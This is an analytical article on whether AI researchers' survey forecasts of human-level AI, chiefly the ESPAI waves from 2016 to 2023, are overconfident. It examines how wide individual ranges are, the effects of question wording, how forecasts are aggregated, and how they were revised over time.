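# Are AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI overconfident?

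## The surveys, and what overconfidence would mean

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when machines will be able to do everything people can, at least as well. Much of the public discussion of these forecasts relies on one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators have sent to AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 they asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and 1,714 researchers gave usable answers. The answers ranged from a few years to hundreds of years away, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

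The answers are so far apart that many respondents' central dates must turn out badly wrong. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methodology that the experts "must each be fairly inaccurate on average", although their combined judgement could still be good. But a forecast can be inaccurate without being overconfident. A researcher who names 2060, and adds that 2030 or 2150 would be no great surprise, has claimed to know very little. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, that researcher will have been 25 years out but not overconfident. To show that the respondents are overconfident, one has to establish how much they claimed to know, and the details of the questionnaire matter for that.

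### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who published at certain leading machine-learning venues in the previous year, individually emailing those whose addresses it can find. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first wave of the survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two.

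| Wave | Population | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2015 authors at two conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at NeurIPS, ICML, three further conferences (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts ran another wave in December 2024, but the 2023 one has remained the usual reference point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 wave as the latest large expert survey.

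Grace and colleagues' survey had a response rate of 15%. They compare this with an analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median of 26% but led them to expect closer to 10% for invitation lists of over 20,000 people, about the size of theirs. In 2023 they also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and they then offered the reward to everyone.

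Response rates matter because people with strong views may be more likely to answer. To limit this, the team's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, which could affect the forecast dates, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when it would arrive, so enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it.

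These checks cannot detect differences that nobody measured. Still, a skewed sample is less of a problem for judging overconfidence than for estimating the field's average date. It could shift that average by some years, but it could not cause respondents to disagree with one another by centuries.

### What the survey asked

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording. Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The standard is demanding because a machine that outperformed people at nearly every task but cost more to run would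 not meet it.

A smaller group, 774 people in 2023, instead answered questions about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task better" and at lower cost than people do. The two milestones look almost the same, but the forecast dates for FAOL are decades later.

For either milestone, respondents give three pairs of a probability and a number of years, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they are given the probabilities and fill in the years, and the fixed-years format does the reverse. Here is how an invented researcher in 2023 might fill in each format for HLMI.

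| Format | The survey supplies | The researcher fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 8 years, 25 years, 58 years |
| Fixed-years | 10 years, 20 years, 40 years | 14%, 38%, 75% |

Both rows express the same belief. In the paper on the 2016 survey Grace and colleagues call the formats "logically equivalent", since each picks out points on a single curve of rising probability. A real respondent sees only one of them, which AI Impacts assigns at random, and real respondents do not in fact treat them as equivalent. (Most of the other timing questions use 50 years where the HLMI question uses 40. An earlier survey introduced the discrepancy by mistake, and the team kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.)

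The formats differ in how directly they show the range needed to judge overconfidence. In the fixed-probabilities version, the researcher gives a 10% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance by 2081, which leaves an 80% chance for the years between. In the fixed-years version, she doesn't state where her 80% range ends. An analyst has to infer her 90% date, which falls 18 years after the last year the survey mentions.

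### From three answers to a published date

The inference works by fitting a curve. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Each curve starts at zero, climbs, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form: a shape, k, and a scale, θ, which stretches it along the time axis. Write F(t) for the curve's probability that HLMI exists within t years, and p₁, p₂, p₃ for the respondent's probabilities at times t₁, t₂, t₃. The 2016 analysis chose k and θ by least squares, that is, to make this sum as small as possible:

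[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

The invented researcher's answers fit k = 2 and θ = 15 years almost exactly, which gives F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/15)e^(−t/15). At t = 25 this comes to 50%, as it should.

Most real answers will fit less neatly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general match three points. The fitted range may therefore differ a little from the one the respondent had in mind. The gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it doesn't naturally represent the view that HLMI may never come. When people wrote "never" or "infinity" in 2023, the team entered 100 million years. It excluded the answers of about 200 people whose probabilities fell over time, because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting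 and combining the curves both require several judgement calls.

To combine them, AI Impacts computes the mean of respondents' probabilities that HLMI will exist by each year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast. In the 2023 survey, it reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The second of those figures, 2047, is the year in which the mean probability reaches one half, which is not necessarily the typical researcher's best guess. Very different groups of people could produce it. If two respondents each give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, their average is 50%. If one gives it 95% and the other 5%, their average is also 50%, but each is nearly certain, and one of them will have given the actual outcome only a 5% chance. The aggregate curve combines each respondent's own doubt with the disagreement between respondents, and nobody can separate the two without the individual answers.

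The shaded band around the published curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it does not help here. In the 2016 analysis, the team computed it by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from their own sample, with repeats allowed, recalculated the average curve, and did this 10,000 times to see how much the curve moved. Such a band narrows as the sample grows. The number of HLMI answers rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which would cut the sampling error roughly in half even if respondents disagreed just as much as before. Grace and colleagues note in their chart's caption that the thinner 2023 band reflects the larger sample and that researchers' predictions had not converged.

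### Calibration, overconfidence and bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen, so that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives ranges is overconfident if the ranges contain the truth less often than the forecaster claims. Bias is a tendency to predict dates that are too early or too late, and it can occur with ranges of any width.

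Suppose three people each give a 50% date and an 80% range for ten separate events, and all ten events then take place.

| Forecaster | Events before the range | Events inside it | Events after it | Events before the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Biased late | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The overconfident forecaster's only fault was giving ranges that were too narrow. Half the events came before the 50% dates and half after, so the forecasts weren't biased toward early or late dates. The biased forecaster gave ranges wide enough to include every event, but nearly all the events happened sooner than the central dates implied. In practice the two faults mix. If the biased forecaster had kept the same central dates but given narrower ranges, several events would have come before the ranges began, and anyone simply counting misses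 would have found overconfidence too. It therefore matters whether the misses come before or after the ranges.

Sensitivity to wording is another, separate fault. If a researcher would answer 2040 to one version of a question and 2060 to another version with the same meaning, either at least one answer misstates what the researcher believes or the researcher had no settled belief. Neither possibility directly shows whether the range around each date was too narrow.

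A single event reveals very little about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster has an 80% chance of HLMI arriving inside their 80% range, and the overconfident forecaster in the table has a 40% chance, so a hit would favour good calibration by only two to one. A miss would favour overconfidence by three to one, but a well-calibrated forecaster would still have a 20% chance of missing. Eight hits in ten unrelated events would favour good calibration by about 28 to one, but HLMI is only one event, and the aggregate forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that it would not arrive before 2047. Polling thousands of people does not solve this problem, because they are all forecasting the same event and one surprise could make most of them wrong together.

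The tests available before then are indirect. The most readily available one is to compare the researchers' answers with one another. If half the researchers' 80% ranges ended before the other half's began, no date could fall within more than half of them, and the group would be overconfident on average whatever the true date proved to be. If the ranges are wide and mostly overlap, disagreement about the central dates is much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Grace and colleagues observe that such different answers limit how many respondents can be close to the truth, but this concerns only the central dates, and a test of overconfidence also needs the widths of the ranges.

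The surveys also included experiments that randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question. The groups should hold similar views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come mostly from the wording. Such a gap is primarily evidence that the answers are unstable. It bears on overconfidence only indirectly, because someone whose 50% date would have moved by decades under an equivalent question had reason to state a wide range.

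The last test is to compare forecasts that have come due with what happened. None of the other tests does this, so only this one can detect bias. The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or winning the World Series of Poker, and in 2016 respondents expected 20 of 32 within ten years. Grace and colleagues expected at the time that the results would show how reliable individual experts were. The test is limited because the milestones are not HLMI, and a researcher might forecast the next few years of poker-playing or robotics well and still have little idea when machines will do everything.

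## How wide individual ranges are, compared with the disagreement between respondents

Critics often say that each expert gives a narrow range of dates for human-level AI, while the forecasts of the group as a whole are spread over a century. If that were true, it would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

| Researcher | 80% range |
|---|---|
| A | 2027–2032 |
| B | 2038–2050 |
| C | 2070–2110 |

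No date falls in more than one of these ranges, so at most one of the three researchers can be right, even though each claimed an 80% chance of being right. But the survey answers for HLMI mostly don't look like this.

### The answers in 2023

Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 survey's answers to the fixed-probabilities question, without any curve fitting. The numbers below are years from the survey date. The middle 70% of answers lie between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

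| Milestone | Probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

For HLMI, the median answers give an 80% range from 5 to 50 years, or 2028 to 2073. The middle 70% of the 50% answers ran from 7 to 50 years. The typical range is therefore about as wide as the disagreement. (The comparison slightly favours the respondents, since the middle 80% of their answers would cover a longer period than the middle 70%.)

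These medians come from separate sets of answers, so there may be no respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50. Many individual ranges could in principle be narrower than the medians suggest, but the table limits how many. About 85% of respondents put their 10% date within 20 years and half put their 90% date at 50 years or later, so at least 35% did both. Their ranges span at least the three decades from 2043 to 2073.

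There is little other evidence on individuals. Neither Adamczewski nor Grace and colleagues report how wide each person's range was, and no published analysis of the ESPAI data seems to do so, although the anonymised answers are public. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* is unusual in charting every participant's interval, but it covers a much smaller and older survey.

Fortunately, it's possible to count how many ranges contain a given date without matching up each person's answers. A range contains the date if it has begun by then and has not yet ended. So, as long as nobody's 90% date comes before their 10% date:

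share of ranges containing a date = share whose 10% date has arrived − share whose 90% date has passed

At most 85% of the HLMI ranges begin by 2040, 17 years after the survey, and at least 15% have ended by then, so at most 70% contain that year. Interpolating between the published percentiles puts the largest share of ranges that contain any one date at roughly 65%, for dates around 2040. The fixed-years answers give a similar figure. If HLMI arrives before 2028 or after 2073, at least half the ranges will miss it.

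The HLMI respondents therefore seem to have been somewhat overconfident as a group, since at most about 65% of their ranges can contain the date, compared with the 80% they claimed. But this is a modest shortfall on one question, and even well-calibrated people would fall short on some questions and make up for it on others.

The answers about FAOL fit the original criticism much better. The typical range is 60 years wide, from 40 to 100 years, while the middle 70% of respondents' answers for a 50% chance span 180 years. The same interpolation suggests that no single date falls within more than about 40% of the ranges.

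### Respondents who were certain

Some respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, which leave no room for error. In the fixed-years format, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within ten years. At least half gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50. Answers of 100% were also common for some narrower milestones. For example, more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

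Adamczewski also looked at the probabilities that respondents' fitted curves imply for particular years. For FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near one. Whether or not FAOL happens by 2080, many respondents' curves will have given the actual outcome a probability near zero. He found no such strong polarisation for HLMI in any year.

This is probably the clearest sign of overconfidence in the survey, but people may write 0% when they mean "less than 1%", and the curve fitting exaggerates some people's certainty. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%.

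### Why the aggregate can be wide when individuals are not

The aggregate forecast's width comes partly from individuals' doubt and partly from their disagreement, and a formula shows how the two add up. Suppose respondent i's own forecast has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², where variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The variance of the averaged forecast is then

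average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

Call the average variance within individuals W and the variance between their means B, so that the total is W + B.

In a hypothetical group, half the members centre their forecasts on 2035 and half on 2055, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast (W) is 25 and the variance between their centres (B) is 100, so the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of about 11 years. Its 80% range runs from 2031 to 2059, while each member's runs from either 2029 to 2041 or 2049 to 2061. If HLMI arrives in 2045, it will fall within the group's range but outside every member's.

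Statisticians call this kind of averaging a linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that it tends to increase spread, which helps explain why it works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, their average is underconfident, by an amount that grows with the disagreement between them.

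A little algebra shows why. Whatever the outcome, the following holds for the individuals' means:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + B

If individuals state the right amount of doubt, their average squared error over many questions will equal W, the average variance of their forecasts. The average squared error of the group's mean will then be W − B, where B is the variance between respondents' mean forecasts. But the averaged forecast has a variance of W + B, which is too large by 2B. So if ESPAI's aggregate curve had the right width, respondents' own ranges would have been too narrow on average.

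The algebra also limits how much well-calibrated people can disagree. A squared error can't be negative, so over many questions B cannot be larger than W unless the individuals are overconfident on average.

### A second panel, close to that limit

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first three monthly surveys of the panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. On questions about quantities, panellists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The team fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and splits the variance of the averaged curve using the formula above. Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

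Experts forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median central estimate was 18%. The median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, and the middle half of experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, so here too the typical individual range was about as wide as the disagreement between experts. Disagreement accounted for more of the variation at longer horizons, rising from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

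At face value, an even split suggests that individuals' ranges are too narrow, because the disagreement between respondents (B) is about as large as the spread within their individual forecasts (W). Their ranges would be wide enough only if the group's average guess were almost exactly right every time. For the 2030 work-hours question, where W was slightly larger, the average guess would typically have to fall within about five percentage points of the truth, even though the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 22 points.

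I would not lean too heavily on this calculation.

The panellists never stated the ends of their distributions, so W depends on the fitted curves beyond the quartiles. Murphy's team warns that the results may be less reliable there. A few extreme respondents can also inflate B.

LEAP also differs from ESPAI in its respondents and questions. LEAP selected prominent people, while ESPAI invited everyone who had recently published at certain venues. LEAP's 339 experts comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and LEAP offers prizes for accuracy. Its early questions were mostly about measurable quantities, such as investment or benchmark scores, and none was about when human-level AI would arrive. The even split is therefore only indirect evidence about ESPAI's respondents.

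### Mean or median

How forecasts are combined affects how much of the disagreement remains visible. AI Impacts takes the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If 60 of 100 respondents give FAOL almost no chance by some year and the other 40 are almost sure of it, the mean is about 40% and the median is close to zero.

In the survey data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so using the median always makes the combined forecast look more confident. The extra confidence comes from the method, not from additional knowledge. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. He has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

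Another option is to average the dates people give for each probability. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* finds that, under certain assumptions, this has better calibration properties than averaging probabilities. But averaging dates fails badly on ESPAI's raw answers, because a few enormous numbers dominate the average and put the mean 90% date for HLMI about 457,000 years away.

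### What the disagreement means

Grace and colleagues leave open how informative their aggregate forecast is. Under the equation for squared errors, disagreement guarantees some individual error, but the group's mean can still be close to the truth if people's mistakes cancel out. They will not cancel out if most researchers make the same mistake, such as underrating the effect of more computing power.

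Respondents may disagree because they have different evidence. A roboticist and a language-model researcher could each draw the right conclusion from what they know and still give different dates. Gneiting and Ranjan's framework allows for this by defining an ideal forecast relative to a particular body of information. Different evidence can excuse a good deal of disagreement, but the limit on B holds whatever the reason people disagree. If ranges as scattered as those for FAOL recurred across many questions, differences in evidence could not by themselves explain them.

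A better defence, at least for FAOL, is that respondents may have been forecasting different things. If one person imagines machines that could do every job in principle and another imagines machines ready to take over every workplace, their ranges can be far apart and both can be right. Murphy and colleagues write detailed rules for how each question will resolve, but still had to drop one about AI in school teaching because forecasters had read it in opposing ways, and ESPAI's definitions are much shorter. Adamczewski notes that part of the spread also comes from respondents' sensitivity to wording, and that a purist might therefore call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of saying that the experts disagree.

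## How rewording the question changes the forecast

Random assignment separates the effect of wording from other causes of disagreement, such as differences in respondents' evidence. Each respondent keeps the same question format throughout the survey, and AI Impacts also randomly chooses who answers about HLMI and who about FAOL. The groups should therefore differ only by chance and in the questions they receive. With hundreds of people in each group, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of decades between their typical answers.

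This reasoning could fail if many more people dropped out of one group than another after the assignment. But Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. The team also discarded some illogical answers, but too few to produce the gaps described below.

A more serious limitation is that each respondent answers only one version of a question, so the surveys can measure how much the typical answer changes with the wording, but not how much any one person's answer would change.

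### Years or probabilities

In 2023, respondents who were asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Those who were asked for probabilities put the 50% point at 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight.

The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so the curve fitting did not create it. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. The other group gave a median probability of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

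The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers for several milestones, and the two groups can be compared directly on at least one date for each milestone.

| Milestone | Years ahead | Probability, fixed-probabilities group | Probability, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
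| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

For truck drivers, both groups put a 50% chance at ten years and differed only on how long the job might last after that. For retail salespeople, the fixed-probabilities group's median answers give an 80% range from 5 to 20 years. The fixed-years group gave 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 91.5% within 50, so its 80% range starts before year 10, probably ends in the 40s, and is at least twice as wide. How overconfident researchers look therefore depends partly on which question format they got.

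The retail question produced a similar gap in 2023. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave a date earlier than 2043 for a 50% chance.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also found the effect in a separate 2019 survey of 289 machine-learning researchers. The survey asked when machines will be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a somewhat easier milestone. The paper reports that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter, but this seems to be a mistake. Its regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date, and the coefficient for the format is −0.570. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The same conversion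 gives timelines 29% shorter for the 2016 ESPAI data, where Grace and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.34.

None of the significant results in the regression by Zhang's team would survive a correction for testing many factors at once, and the team asks anyone who cites the regression to say so. Taken alone, the regression would be weak evidence. But rewording the question shifted forecasts in the same direction in all three ESPAI waves, and AI Impacts had already seen this effect when it tried out the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

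Nobody has established why rewording the question changes the forecast. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues call for research on both points. One possibility is that people without a settled view tend to write small numbers. This habit would make forecasts earlier when people are asked for a number of years and later when they are asked for a probability, which matches the direction of the observed difference. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the groups agreed on the central date for truck drivers.

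### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. The 2023 aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, and the difference also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The gap appears in both the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. In 2023, the median probability of reaching HLMI within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for FAOL.

Respondents also put the two milestones in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation consists of tasks, then machines can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that respondents put HLMI before FAOL, and even before the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher. The median forecasts for a 50% chance were 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for AI researcher. However, Grace and colleagues acknowledge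 that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

The two sets of questions also differ in their instructions and placement. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted accompanies the HLMI question but not the FAOL question. Respondents reach the FAOL question after first estimating when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation that they expect to be among the last replaced, and give dates for it, before answering the FAOL question.

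The surveys varied all these features together. Random assignment can therefore establish that the two sets of questions produce different answers, but not which feature is responsible. Grace and colleagues say they do not know. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues listed four possible explanations:

- Respondents may expect a major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question tells them to ignore.
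- Thinking about particular jobs may change their expectations.
- They may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.
- They may take FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility.

No published experiment has tested any of these separately, but the existing answers make some of them more plausible than others.

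Disruption can hardly explain most of the gap. In the fixed-years group, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, and for FAOL it was 6.0%. If the two milestones were the same event and FAOL respondents differed only in allowing for disruption, they would need to think there was about a two-in-three chance that disruption would prevent full automation that would otherwise have arrived within the decade. The 20-year figures, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply almost the same chance. Very few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the near future of science.

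Manual work also does not seem to have been the main obstacle respondents saw to automation, though some may well have had robots in mind. Among the occupations they expected to be automated last, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom do work with their hands, came third with 56.

The effect of thinking about particular jobs is a more plausible explanation. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group's median forecasts for the occupation they had named were 50, 100 and 200 years. Their median forecasts for FAOL, given immediately afterwards, were 50, 90 and 200 years. Many people seem to have thought of the hardest job to automate and then reused their forecast for it. That would be sensible, since labor is not fully automated until the last occupation is. Respondents who went straight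 to HLMI had no such prompt. However, this is only a pattern in the answers. A proper test would ask some people about FAOL without the preceding questions, or about HLMI after them.

The adoption explanation is the hardest to check because a respondent who ignored the instruction about feasibility would have given a later date, and readers can't tell from the date alone why it is later.

### How the gaps compare with people's ranges

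A change in wording matters more for overconfidence if it moves the forecast outside the range people gave. The two question formats give central dates for HLMI of 2040 and 2057, both well inside the range of 2028 to 2073 from the median fixed-probabilities answers.

A rough calculation suggests that respondents should widen their ranges only slightly to account for the effect of question format. If the typical HLMI forecast is treated as a bell curve whose 80% range is 45 years wide, its standard deviation is about 17.6 years. The formats move the central date about 8.5 years to either side of their midpoint. If a respondent adds this as a separate source of error, the standard deviation rises to √(17.6² + 8.5²), or about 20 years, and the 80% range grows to 50 years. Real forecasts are lopsided, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

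The gap between HLMI and FAOL is wide enough that, in the median fixed-probabilities answers, each central date falls outside the other's range. The central date for FAOL is 70 years away, 20 years after the HLMI range ends, and the central date for HLMI is 20 years before the FAOL range begins.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so each group would probably have answered the other question much as the other group did. The two typical ranges can therefore be checked against each other. The FAOL range begins in 2063 and the HLMI range ends in 2073. If FAOL must come no later than HLMI, both ranges can be right only if both milestones arrive between 2063 and 2073. Otherwise at least one range is wrong, even though respondents gave each an 80% chance of being right.

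This is the best evidence of overconfidence from the wording experiments, and it can be assessed before the outcome is known. But it assumes that respondents understood the questions as AI Impacts wrote them. If they took FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced every worker, the two ranges would not conflict, and the respondents would have misread a question without necessarily being overconfident.

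Many respondents may also have had no settled belief to report. Grace's team estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and the timing of HLMI was only one of its topics. Someone who works out both a date and a range on the spot may give a range that expresses little more than a feeling about which numbers look reasonable. Such a range can still be too narrow and mislead anyone who relies on it, but this is a different fault from that of an expert who has studied the question for years and dismissed the alternatives too quickly.

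If the two milestones are nearly the same, at least one of the central forecasts, 20 years or 70, must be far from the truth, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

Rewording affects answers to some questions more than others. In 2023, half of those asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.56). Three differently worded questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, had median answers of 5% or 10%. The timing questions seem unusually sensitive to wording, perhaps because they ask people to date an event they can barely picture, on a scale with no upper end.

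### Which answer to use

Grace and colleagues caution that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, then even the aggregate answer to any particular question is not an accurate guide. When the wording causes the same error in everyone, averaging more answers does not remove it. Grace and colleagues also mention a far more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from swings of that size.

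In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that the gap between the 2047 forecast for HLMI and the 2116 forecast for automating all occupations "makes no sense", because machines that outperformed people at everything would not leave some occupations beyond automation for another 69 years. He thinks researchers were probably thinking more clearly about HLMI, so he would mostly take 2047 as their view and use 2116 only for comparison with similarly worded surveys.

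The logical complaint is sound, but it doesn't show which of the two dates to discard. The FAOL respondents had just answered several questions about particular jobs, so their answer was arguably the more considered one.

The surveys also contain an indirect forecast of human-level AI, which favours the HLMI date over the FAOL date. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it has covered in that time. An area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 at the same pace. In 2023 the median of these projections was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, each projection concerns a single area, and AI won't reach human-level performance at everything until the slowest area does.

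The HLMI date is also closer than the FAOL date to other forecasts from the time. Grace's team lists a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, 2040 from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra and 2060 from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. The FAOL forecast is later than all of them. This is fairly weak support for the HLMI date, because some of these forecasts were for less demanding milestones than HLMI, and forecasters can agree and still be wrong.

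Adamczewski would combine the two questions instead of choosing between them, largely for a practical reason. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Publishing the results separately had in effect let readers pick one, and they nearly always picked HLMI, the earlier date. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so an objection in principle to combining differently worded questions would apply to their own headline figure.

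He gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight and takes the median of the individual curves. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and the merged forecast is hard to interpret. A quarter of the individual curves give less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter give more than 60%, but some of that spread is between people who answered different questions. Averaging HLMI and FAOL is reasonable if they are two imperfect ways of asking about the same belief. But if many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, the average mixes forecasts of two different events, and 2073 is not a good estimate for either.

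## How the forecasts moved between surveys, and how past forecasts turned out

AI Impacts asks almost the same questions in each survey, so changes in wording cannot explain much of the movement in the forecasts. These are the years when the aggregate forecasts reached 50%.

| Wave | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
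| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Over the first six years, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the December 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again, although at least one, about mathematics, did not.

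### When a revision is a fault

A large revision can be a reasonable response to news, but a good forecaster should not revise in a direction she could have predicted. If she expects next year's evidence to bring her date forward from 2060 to 2047, she already has reason to say 2047. Her probability today should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 might think she is equally likely to be at 60% or 20% in a year, but she should not expect to be at 60%.

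Dates are a small exception, because each year that passes without HLMI rules out the earliest ones, so the 50% date should drift later. The hypothetical researcher who in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years would, after seven years without it, move her date from 2048 to about 2050.

Repeated revisions in one direction would suggest bias, but the surveys don't clearly show them. The HLMI date held steady and then moved sharply earlier once, while the FAOL date moved later before it moved earlier. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a median 50% date of around 2040–2050 and a 90% date of 2075. They asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard than HLMI. If the surveys are compared directly despite this difference, expert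 forecasts moved later, held steady, and then returned to roughly where they had been.

Forecasts for the narrower milestones moved much less than those for HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Researchers seem to have revised mainly their forecasts about the distant future, where they had the least evidence.

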